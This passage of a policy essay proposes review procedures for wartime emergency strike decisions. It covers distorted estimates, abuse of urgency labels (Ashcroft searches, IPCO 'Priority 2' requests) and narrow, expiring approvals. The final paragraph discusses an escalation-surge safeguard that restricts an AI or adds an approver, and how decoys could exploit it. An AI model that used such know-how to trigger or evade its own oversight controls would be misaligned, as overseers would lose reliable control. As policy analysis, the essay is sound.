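Its inputs are also easy to distort. The people who want to strike will often supply q, and they may care less about deaths in the other country when they estimate M. The panel and the government should agree in peacetime on values for M that include the risk of a wider war. The estimate of q should come from independent sensors and the record of past false alarms. The duty officer needs to know if a small change in any number would reverse the answer.

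### When everything becomes an emergency

The obvious objection is that a state will call every operation an emergency. Ashcroft approved emergency searches at almost fifty times his predecessors' average monthly rate. Many of the requests may have been justified, because the country had just been attacked, but we cannot tell how many from the totals alone.

British experience with communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, gives clearer evidence of misuse. Public authorities can mark a request "Priority 2" to ask IPCO for an answer within six hours. The share of requests with this label more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 percent. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label, and the extra work delayed routine requests. IPCO raised the problem with the authorities and police chiefs, and by November the share had fallen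 to 18 percent. If officials exaggerate urgency just to get an answer sooner, a government that wants a war will be tempted to do the same. But the decline suggests that officials use such labels more honestly when somebody tracks and questions their use.

The three paths give officials less reason to declare an emergency, because a declaration can bring a quick answer about facts but cannot get a new theory approved. For every emergency, the panel should ask when officials first knew of the danger and when they wrote the legal argument. A last-minute deadline does not excuse a government that had weeks to seek review, as the American government did before the boat strikes. The panel should also publish the number of declarations and the share it later rejected. An official with two rejected declarations in a year could lose the power to make another.

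A government might react by disguising a new theory as an old one, or by asking for a very broad list of approved responses. The detector is the main defense against disguised theories. To keep the list narrow, the panel should approve each response separately, give each approval an expiry date, and exclude any attack on another country's territory.

Blycha and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which a surge of escalations automatically narrows what the AI may do or adds a second approver. This would work well against a bank's poorly designed software. In a war it could be dangerous, because an enemy could send hundreds of decoys to trigger the restriction just before the real attack. Armed forces should instead call in more duty officers and lawyers when requests surge, and keep the approved interceptors running throughout.
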